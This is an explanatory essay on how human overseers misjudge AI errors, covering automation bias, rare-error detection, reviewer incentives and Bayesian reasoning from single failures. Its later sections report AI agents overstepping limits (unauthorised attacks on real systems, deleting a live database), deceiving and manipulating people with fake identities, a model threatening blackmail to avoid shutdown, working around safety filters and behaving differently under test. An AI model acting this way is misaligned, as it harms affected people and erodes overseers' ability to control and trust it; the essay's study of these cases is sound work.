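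Complaints may not expose such a bias, because rejected candidates rarely learn who else applied. People may also react less strongly if the bias does come to light. Bigman and colleagues found in 2023 that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Renier and colleagues' participants similarly blamed an algorithm less than a person for the same wrong rejection. An employer that relies on public anger to detect bias may therefore take longer to discover a biased system than a biased manager.

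### People who learn the system's mistake

Working with a biased system can also change a person's own judgement. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed this with an invented disease. Participants diagnosed patients by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. Some had help from an AI system that was always wrong about images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones (or the reverse, for half the participants) and right about every other kind.

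In the first experiment, with 169 students, those without AI help misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten misleading images, and those with help misclassified 2.2. The second experiment, with 199 participants, added a round in which nobody had help. Those who had previously used the AI still misclassified 18% of the misleading images, compared with 5% for those who had never used it.

In the third experiment, half of the 197 participants worked with the AI first and then without it, and the other half did the reverse. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the misleading images wrong while using it and 33% after the researchers told them it was off. Those who started alone got only 7% wrong, but this rose to 37% once they had the AI's help, so their earlier successful practice did not protect them.

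The bias also spread to new cases. Some images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who hadn't used it yet.

In the second experiment, 58% of participants who had used the AI said they had detected errors, as did 81% of participants in the third. Vicente and Matute didn't establish how many had realized that the errors all affected one kind of image. Someone who knew only that the AI was occasionally wrong wouldn't know which of their own habits to correct.

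These participants had only just learned the task, and the round without help came soon after the round with it, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts or how strongly it would affect experts. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The follow-up itself found that warning people about AI error reduced the bias they acquired.

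In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 120 participants to watch moving dots and estimate what percentage were moving to the right. The study compared three algorithms. A biased one gave estimates that were about 25 points too high on average. Another made errors that were just as large on average but were too high or too low at random. The third was always correct.

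Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Their estimates were 0.6 points too high before they worked with any algorithm and 2.7 points too high while they worked with the biased one. The algorithm with random errors caused no significant shift. When another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for longer, their estimates became 5 points too high. These changes are small on a 100-point scale, but anyone who compared the two algorithms by their average error would have rated them equally good.

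Participants didn't realise how much the biased algorithm had affected them. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the measured influence of the two was about the same. They also said the biased algorithm had influenced them no more than the one with random errors.

### How a small bias can grow

Glickman and Sharot also followed a bias from people to an AI system and back to people. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was mostly sad or mostly happy. Exactly half of the groups were mostly sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those judgements chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants chose "sad" 50% of the time before they worked with the network. While they worked with it, their own first answers were "sad" 56% of the time on average, rising to 61% in the last round.

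The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements it was trained on were inconsistent. In a separate test, Glickman and Sharot took correct labels, changed enough of them to create a 3-point bias towards "sad", and trained the network on the result. It reproduced the 3-point bias. When they added the same bias to random labels, the network classified every face as "sad". Random labels can't be predicted from the faces, so the network could best minimize its errors by always choosing the slightly more common label.

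People who saw other people's judgements instead of the network's didn't become more biased. Part of the difference came from whether the network was labelled as an AI or a person. When participants disagreed with the network, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was a person.

The loop in this experiment was short and artificial, but the benefit office could easily create a longer one by training model B's replacement on decisions that caseworkers had made with model B's help. The new model could then learn to undervalue seasonal work too. Model B may affect checking sooner than that. The calculation that 100 files per group would reveal the rural problem assumes that the supervisor knows the right decision in each case. A supervisor who learned to assess seasonal income by watching model B might judge its refusals to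 be correct, and then the error rates would look equal however many files they checked.

### A slowdown that developers did not feel

People can also fail to notice a loss spread over many cases when the loss is their own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 software developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

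Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The uncertainty was large, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer, but even 2% longer is far from a 20% saving.

The developers recorded their own times, and Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from those records. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours of work, and never did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who spent two hours on a task with AI could not know that it would probably have taken about 1 hour 40 minutes without it.

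The result is a poor guide to how useful AI tools are now. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, but it can't say by how much.

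The experiment had therefore lost many of the tasks where AI might have helped most, and METR knew this only because it had asked developers what they were leaving out. Asking developers how much faster they work is easier, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt their answers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group METR examined, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

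## How can the same person overreact to errors and miss them?

To react to an error, an overseer must first notice it and then decide what it implies about the system. People go wrong at these two steps for different reasons. A caseworker who distrusts model A because of the "dead" applicants can still sign its ordinary wrong refusals, because distrusting the system doesn't make its plausible mistakes easier to notice.

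### Noticing errors that rarely occur

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

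*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated *sensitivity* (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) from the *criterion* (how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target). When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

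Part of this shift is sensible. To end up with as few wrong decisions as possible, a reviewer should reject an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right, where p is the system's error rate. That ratio is 1 when half the outputs are wrong, 24 when 4% are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong. The table shows the best results for one reviewer whose skill stays the same throughout, under the standard bell-curve version of signal detection theory:

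| Error rate | Best catch rate | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 4% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

If this reviewer kept catching 84% of model A's 400 errors, they would fix 336 and wrongly reject about 1,520 correct decisions. So a low catch rate isn't a bias if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In the benefit office, a false alarm might only mean a second look at the file, while a miss means an applicant loses their money. A reviewer there should accept many more false alarms than in the table.

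The effect was stronger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caseworkers who seldom learn how their decisions turned out may therefore be less affected than people in the laboratory. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden their definition of a target as real targets become rare. Feedback that emphasizes misses can also make people more willing to report a target, which fits the improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after programmers learned which of their solutions had failed.

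Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a sign that the published effect is too large. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because the necessary data were missing. Searching an image for a weapon is also only partly like reading a refusal letter for a flaw in its reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls and regularly asked them whether their thoughts had drifted. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. An undo button would help a caseworker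 who had answered too quickly, but not one whose mind had wandered.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Model A's "dead" applicants make up 0.02% of its decisions, so a caseworker could easily sign one of those refusals too. The office hears about these errors because the applicants notice them.

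### Paying someone to stay alert

A reviewer who could catch an error may also decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that reviewers must be paid more to stay careful as the AI improves, and called this the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection is "quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

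Suppose that reading a file carefully costs a caseworker effort worth $1 and catches half of all errors, while signing without reading catches none. The office pays a bonus for each correct decision. The bonus has to satisfy:

bonus ≥ cost of careful reading ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

At model A's error rate of 4%, careful reading changes the outcome of one file in 50, so the bonus must be at least $50. The minimum rises to $200 at an error rate of 1% and $2,000 at 0.1%. The office would also pay the bonus on almost every file, because almost every decision is correct whether or not anyone has read the file.

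Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the cost of keeping people careful grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more complicated rules based only on accuracy, the cost must still grow without limit, but the lower bound they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate falls from 4% to 0.1%, 1/p grows 40-fold and its logarithm only about twofold, so a well-designed rule might make the problem much milder.

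The proofs assume that pay can't go below zero. A $50 fine for each wrong decision would give a caseworker the same incentive as the $50 bonus and cost the office far less. But at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would have to be $2,000, and few people would take a job on those terms.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and rewarding people for catching them. If the office planted a wrong recommendation in 5% of files and paid $40 for each one caught, a caseworker who caught them all would earn an average of $2 per file, however rarely the model itself erred. This works only if caseworkers can't tell which files contain planted errors without reading them carefully.

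These are models of people who weigh effort against money, and real reviewers have other motives. Beck and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy bonuses had no consistent effect on people checking an AI's figures. But some field evidence suggests that better AI makes people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with a worse one.

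The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests that an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, but the case for doing so is limited. If a model makes 400 errors and reviewers catch half, 200 remain. A model that makes fewer than 200 errors would leave fewer even if nobody reviewed its output, so it would be the better choice unless its errors were more serious.

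### Drawing conclusions from the errors people notice

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this the *availability heuristic* in 1973. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of names, such as one with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. About four in five wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. They had heard every name, so the mistake came from what they remembered. Similarly, Model A's two "dead" applicants come to mind more easily than hundreds of disputed income calculations.

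Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is also easier to lose than to gain. When students rated how news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, bad news generally had a larger effect than good news. Slovic thought this was partly because bad events are visible and specific, whereas good performance usually means that nothing happens. But this kind of asymmetry isn't always a bias. If people already expect a system to be right 96% of the time, they learn very little from one more correct decision and more from an error.

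People's expectations of an aid also affect how they react to its errors. Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. In their 2002 paper, people expected the aid to do better than a human helper. In their 2003 paper, people who saw an aid err came to distrust even a reliable one, unless they had an explanation of why it might make mistakes.

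The belief that a machine is nearly perfect can cause both failures. It gives a reviewer little reason to check, so ordinary errors get through, and it makes any error the reviewer does notice more shocking.

However, people don't overreact to every error. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

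This result counts against the idea that any visible error destroys trust. But a person who learns too slowly from ordinary results can still be shaken by an absurd one. Biswas and colleagues were testing how people learn accuracy rates, so their experiment doesn't settle how much extra weight people give an absurd error.

### Meeting errors and reading about them

Whether people give a rare event too much or too little weight depends on how they learn about it. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered people choices such as a sure 3 points or an 80% chance of 4 points. Some read a description of the odds. Others sampled the options as often as they liked before choosing, typically about 15 times in total. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The 20% chance of getting nothing put off the readers but hardly affected the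 samplers.

Small samples explain part of the difference. Someone who draws seven times from that gamble has a 21% chance of getting something every time. In the benefit office, a caseworker who handles 500 of model A's files a month has about a 30% chance of going a whole year without seeing a "dead" applicant, and might reasonably feel that the model never does anything absurd. A director who reads incident reports learns about both cases every month but sees none of the 9,600 correct decisions.

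The two could therefore err in opposite directions about the same model. But Hertwig and colleagues told their readers the exact odds, while an incident report may not mention how many cases the system handled. The director may therefore be guessing at an unknown chance rather than giving too much weight to a known small one. The caseworker might not stay calm after first encountering a "dead" applicant, because people who sampled gave more weight to their latest draws.

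### How the two steps combine

A simple formula shows how the steps can work together. It is an illustration rather than the result of a study, and the numbers in it are invented:

felt error = number of errors × chance of noticing each one × weight in memory

Suppose the office notices an ordinary error with probability 0.2 and gives it a weight of 1. It always notices an absurd error and gives it a weight of 50. Model A makes 398 ordinary errors and 2 absurd ones, so its felt error is 398 × 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 50, or about 180. Model B makes 600 ordinary errors and no absurd ones, so its felt error is 600 × 0.2 × 1 = 120. Model A makes a third fewer errors than Model B, but its felt error is 50% higher.

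| What the office perceives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every error, all with equal weight | 400 | 600 |
| A fifth of ordinary errors, all with equal weight | 82 | 120 |
| Every error, with absurd ones weighted 50 | 498 | 600 |
| A fifth of ordinary errors, with absurd ones weighted 50 | 180 | 120 |

With these numbers, the office would prefer model B only if it both gave absurd errors extra weight and missed most of the ordinary ones. Someone who sincerely thinks an absurd refusal is 50 times as bad as an ordinary one should still choose model A if they know about all the errors. If the office missed four-fifths of the ordinary errors, any weight above about 20 would make B look better, compared with 101 if it noticed them all.

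Suppose a new version of model A still makes 2 absurd errors a month but only 38 ordinary ones, and the chance of noticing an ordinary error falls to 0.1 because errors are rarer. Total errors drop by 90%, from 400 to 40, but felt error drops by only 42%, from about 180 to 104. Absurd errors make up 96% of felt error, up from 56%. By this formula, people's opinion of the system would lag well behind its performance and depend almost entirely on its strangest failures. This prediction would fail if the supplier removed absurd errors as quickly as ordinary ones.

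Despite the lower catch rate, the number of unnoticed errors would fall from about 318 to 34 a month. Growth in use could cancel that gain. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the volume of outputs, p the error rate and d the chance of detection. If the office used the new version for ten times as many applications, it would miss about 340 errors a month, slightly more than with the old version, and would hear about 20 absurd ones.

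The two steps can also affect each other, which the formula doesn't account for. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability change the effort they put in. An absurd error might lower a caseworker's opinion of model A and so make them check its ordinary refusals more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative signs of this effect in programmers, but it seemed to fade after one faultless task.

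### Studies that measured both failures

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both failures in 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public, who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. For the easier rounds with AI advice, Kahn and colleagues report these figures:

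| Share of rounds | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 45% probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so these numbers may overstate how much more often people reject good advice than accept bad advice. The percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets. Those totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, roughly 1,580 and 520, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If about half the advice was right, participants "rejected" right advice around nine times in ten, a rate that is most likely so high because some of these agreements were counted as rejections.

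Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but their other results suggest that confidence is the more likely explanation. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study offers little evidence of aversion to algorithms in particular.

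The figures for automation bias are easier to interpret, but they understate how often wrong advice misled participants because they also count rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets followed the advice in rounds where it was wrong, after adjusting for differences between participants. They suggest that military education may explain the gap, though the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

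*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found both problems. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and to a lesser extent because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Such a person would ignore good advice after forming a firm opinion, and accept bad advice if a confident prediction had discouraged them from forming one.

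Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the suggestions. Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%, but these are shares of different things:

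- **Under-reliance** is the share of cases in which the team kept its answer, out of those in which the team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer somewhere in its output.
- **Over-reliance** is the share of cases in which the team changed its answer, out of those in which the team was right and at least one AI was wrong.

The percentages therefore don't show that one failure was about twice as common as the other. The paper's other figures imply about 20 cases of under-reliance and at most about 10 of over-reliance, out of 1,440 decisions. Both counts also leave out the roughly half of all cases in which the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it. In those cases, the team adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. Accepting a wrong answer often didn't make the result worse, because the team had no better one. But under the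 broader definition of over-reliance, which includes accepting any wrong output, these teams over-relied far more often than 1.7% of the time.

Teams did much worse when their mistake was harder to notice. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Among these players, agreement from one AI was a much bigger obstacle to using good advice than any general dislike of AI.

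Another part of the game comes closer to testing how people react to errors they have seen. The AI partners could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points, but the team could mute a partner for the rest of the game. After only the opening of a question about a "large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat", one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

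Gor and colleagues compared each muting decision with the best moment to mute in hindsight. Teams muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time, but the early decisions came almost ten questions too soon in a game of twenty. This roughly matches the two-step account, in which teams are usually slow to act on accumulating mistakes but occasionally abandon a useful partner very early. However, Gor and colleagues don't report whether absurd errors prompted the early decisions. Some delay was also unavoidable, because teams had no reason to mute a partner until they had seen it make mistakes. Muting still benefited eight of the nine teams.

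## When is a strong reaction to a single error right?

How much one error should change an overseer's mind depends on what the error is evidence of and how the overseer heard about it. Under the same starting assumptions, one absurd mistake can raise the chance that a system is broken from 2% to 67%, or only to 3%.

### Learning an error rate from one mistake

Two managers may both expect a new model to get 1% of decisions wrong, even though one has only the supplier's estimate and the other has seen the results of a large trial. Statisticians often describe such expectations with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It represents a person's knowledge as if they had already seen *a* errors and *b* correct decisions, so they expect an error rate of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each new error adds 1 to *a*, and each correct decision adds 1 to *b*.

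| Expected error rate | Supplier's estimate only, Beta(1, 99) | Large trial, Beta(10, 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any new cases | 1% | 1% |
| After one error | 2 ÷ 101 ≈ 2% | 11 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 1.1% |
| After one error and 99 correct decisions | 2 ÷ 200 = 1% | 11 ÷ 1,100 = 1% |

The manager who has only the supplier's estimate is right to double it after one error. A colleague who has seen the trial might call that an overreaction, because the colleague has more evidence about the error rate. If the next 99 decisions are correct, both managers should return to 1%, because they expected one error in 100. Even if the doubled estimate is correct, the model is right 98% of the time, so the error doesn't justify calling it useless.

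This calculation treats all errors alike, but an absurd error may deserve more weight because it can indicate what kind of system the office has bought.

### Telling a broken system from a sound one

Suppose 2% of systems are broken. A broken system makes an absurd error once in 100 cases, and a sound one once in 10,000. Among a million new systems, 20,000 would be broken, and 200 of those would make an absurd error on their first case. Of the 980,000 sound systems, 98 would do the same. So if the office's new system makes an absurd error on its first case, the chance that it is broken is 200 in 298, or about 67%.

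An ordinary error would be much weaker evidence that a system is broken. If broken systems made ordinary errors in 6% of cases and sound systems did in 4%, one such error would raise the chance that the system is broken only from 2% to 3%. The absurd error is stronger evidence because it is 100 times as common in broken systems as in sound ones, and its strangeness alone would not be enough. People may overestimate that ratio if they assume that whatever is easy for a human is easy for an AI.

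Later cases can reverse the conclusion. Each clean case is slightly more likely to come from a sound system, and cuts the odds that the system is broken by about 1%:

| What the office knows | Chance that the system is broken |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| An absurd error on the first case | 67% |
| That error and 100 clean cases | 43% |
| That error and 500 clean cases | 1.4% |
| That error and 5,000 clean cases | Practically zero |
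| Only that 10,000 cases included at least one absurd error | 3% |

"Practically zero" overstates the certainty, because the calculation allows for only two kinds of system. A model might fail only for widows whose records are linked to a dead husband's, and 5,000 error-free decisions about other people would be little evidence of how it handles those widows. Error-free decisions from before a software update may also be a poor guide to the new version.

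The 3% in the last row is the result of selection. If a reporter searches a month's 10,000 decisions for the strangest one and publishes it, the story hardly helps a reader tell a sound system from a broken one, because a sound system would make at least one absurd error in 63% of such months and a broken one practically always would. The total number of absurd errors would help a great deal. A sound system averages one in 10,000 cases and a broken one averages 100, so model A's two "dead" applicants a month fit a sound system far better.

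Even a small chance that a system is broken can justify pausing it. A pause makes sense when that chance, multiplied by the harm the pause would prevent, exceeds the harm it would cause. If the chance is 67%, the harm prevented has to be at least 1.5 times the harm caused, and if it is 3%, about 32 times. Even the higher threshold is easily met if the pause lasts an afternoon and the system might be cutting off people's income. A manager who pauses the model after reading the newspaper story may therefore be acting sensibly, provided they don't also conclude that the model is probably broken.

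### When an average is the wrong guide

An error rate can be accurate and still mislead if a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose a system loses $100 in one case per 100, $1,000 in one case per 1,000, $10,000 in one case per 10,000, and so on without limit. Each size of loss adds $1 to the average loss per case, so the true average is infinite. But an auditor who checks 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no loss above $1,000, and will typically calculate an average of around $2. Real losses have a limit, but it may be far larger than any loss in the audit. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a coding agent that used one command to delete a live system holding two and a half years of students' work, which would count as only one error in a tally of the agent's commands.

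An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 offices use copies of one model, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the copies fail independently, about ten offices have a problem on a typical day. If they all depend on the same data feed, all 1,000 may fail on one day in 100 and none on the other 99. Each office's record shows a 1% failure rate either way. When the cause is shared, the first failure anyone notices is an urgent warning to the other 999 offices.

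In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents of this kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. One incident consisted of four separate runs of the same exercise, and the model attacked the same real company in all four. Those runs are good evidence that another copy of the model would make the same attack in the same situation, but they are little better than a single run as evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

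Errors can also spread from one copy to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In ten of them, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The overall rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) isn't a reliable estimate of how often a lone agent would take such actions. It is also a poor guide to any one model, because nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in only 43 of the 122.

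A single error also justifies a strong reaction when people can cause it on purpose. Suppose a fault makes model A wrongly approve one in 10,000 ordinary applications, or about one a month. If 100 applicants learn how to trigger it, that month's wrong approvals rise to about 101, although the model hasn't changed. The old rate described people who weren't trying to exploit the fault. One demonstration is therefore enough reason to repair it and keep testing for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes repeated tests against known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

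One counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. If model A's supplier promises that it never records a living applicant as dead, a single confirmed case proves the promise false, however many thousands of decisions were right. The case wouldn't disprove a promise that this almost never happens. Overseers sometimes assume that something never happens without saying so. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Then an agent invented several identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but the attempt alone showed that the instruction was needed.

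A single error disproves only the claims it contradicts. A wrong refusal disproves "this model never errs", but not "this model never treats rural applicants unfairly". Researchers have argued over this distinction in work on whether AI systems deliberately deceive people.

### The dispute over anecdotes about scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) argue that much of the evidence for AI *scheming* rests on striking examples. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and this became famous as a sign of linguistic creativity. But her observers had no estimate of how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist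 Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

One of the AI examples Summerfield and colleagues discuss is a well-known story about GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. It supposedly tried to hire a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues are happy for researchers to keep giving examples, but ask them to add how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, and to include comparison conditions that could reveal a more mundane explanation.

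Anecdotes may not be enough even when the worst case is what matters. A tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which. One bad call disproves the claim that the player always calls correctly, but it doesn't show that the player cheats.

Some of the researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticised defended the use of extreme examples. In one Anthropic experiment, a model read fictional emails showing that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, said the team had deliberately closed off harmless options, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Lynch wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risk. Ryan Greenblatt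 of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had led a study that Summerfield and colleagues praised for its strong comparison condition, and objected to being grouped with weaker work. José Orallo of Cambridge University agreed with the critics, and said researchers should ask how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that one confirmed example is enough to put a threat on the list of concerns, but that its rank should depend on how often it would occur in realistic use and how much harm it would do. Mayne thinks "scary demos" probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but that they could damage the field's credibility and make progress harder to measure.

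The tennis example is persuasive for simple behaviour, but less so for elaborate behaviour. A single wrong call could easily be an accident. Creating several false identities and then editing earlier messages to look harmless takes many steps that fit together, so chance is a poor explanation even if it happens only once. One such case can establish that a model is capable of the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs or that the model has a hidden goal of its own. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the researcher Melanie Mitchell traces the 2026 incidents to the much older problem of AI systems finding unexpected shortcuts to the goals people give them.

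Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that the stakes are high enough to accept almost any data as evidence of scheming. They are right that the stakes shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely scheming is. But higher stakes should lower the probability at which people take precautions, as when the manager pauses a model that is probably sound. A researcher can say that the evidence is weak and still recommend a safeguard that takes little effort.

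### Incidents reported alongside rates

A count of incidents doesn't on its own show how often they happen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for screenshots and shared conversations, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming in 183,420 transcripts. That is 0.4% of the transcripts, but the posts were found with search terms about AI and scheming, so the figure isn't the share of all AI conversations that involve scheming. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study's six months, while posts that discussed scheming rose 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models, heavier use of agents or better reporting could each have contributed. They describe their examples as "real-world proofs of existence", a claim that doesn't require a rate.

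METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them (57%) involved both overstepping limits and deception. METR picked 18 of the 44 as the most interesting examples from a larger set of cheating attempts in its own tests, so the 57% share may not hold outside this collection.

AI companies now often describe incidents and also report how frequently they occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

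A rate can be just as misleading as an anecdote if it covers the wrong cases. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. But few of those transcripts would have put a model in a similar situation. When Anthropic recreated one such situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An overseer deciding whether to run another exercise like that one needs the 80% rate, because the overall rate would badly understate the risk.

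Recreating an incident is also a good answer to the tennis problem, because researchers can rerun the same situation many times. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It then reran Mythos 5 from points within the original incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Another model had stopped its attack in the original incident once it realised that its target was real, but it continued on most reruns. Its good behaviour the first time may have been luck, so judging it by that one reassuring case could mislead.

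Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Transformer reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research, which had tested Astra, considered Astra's low rates weak evidence because of this problem. Greenblatt was also unimpressed that some specific misbehaviours had dropped from a high rate to almost zero, because the company might have fixed those behaviours without fixing what caused them.

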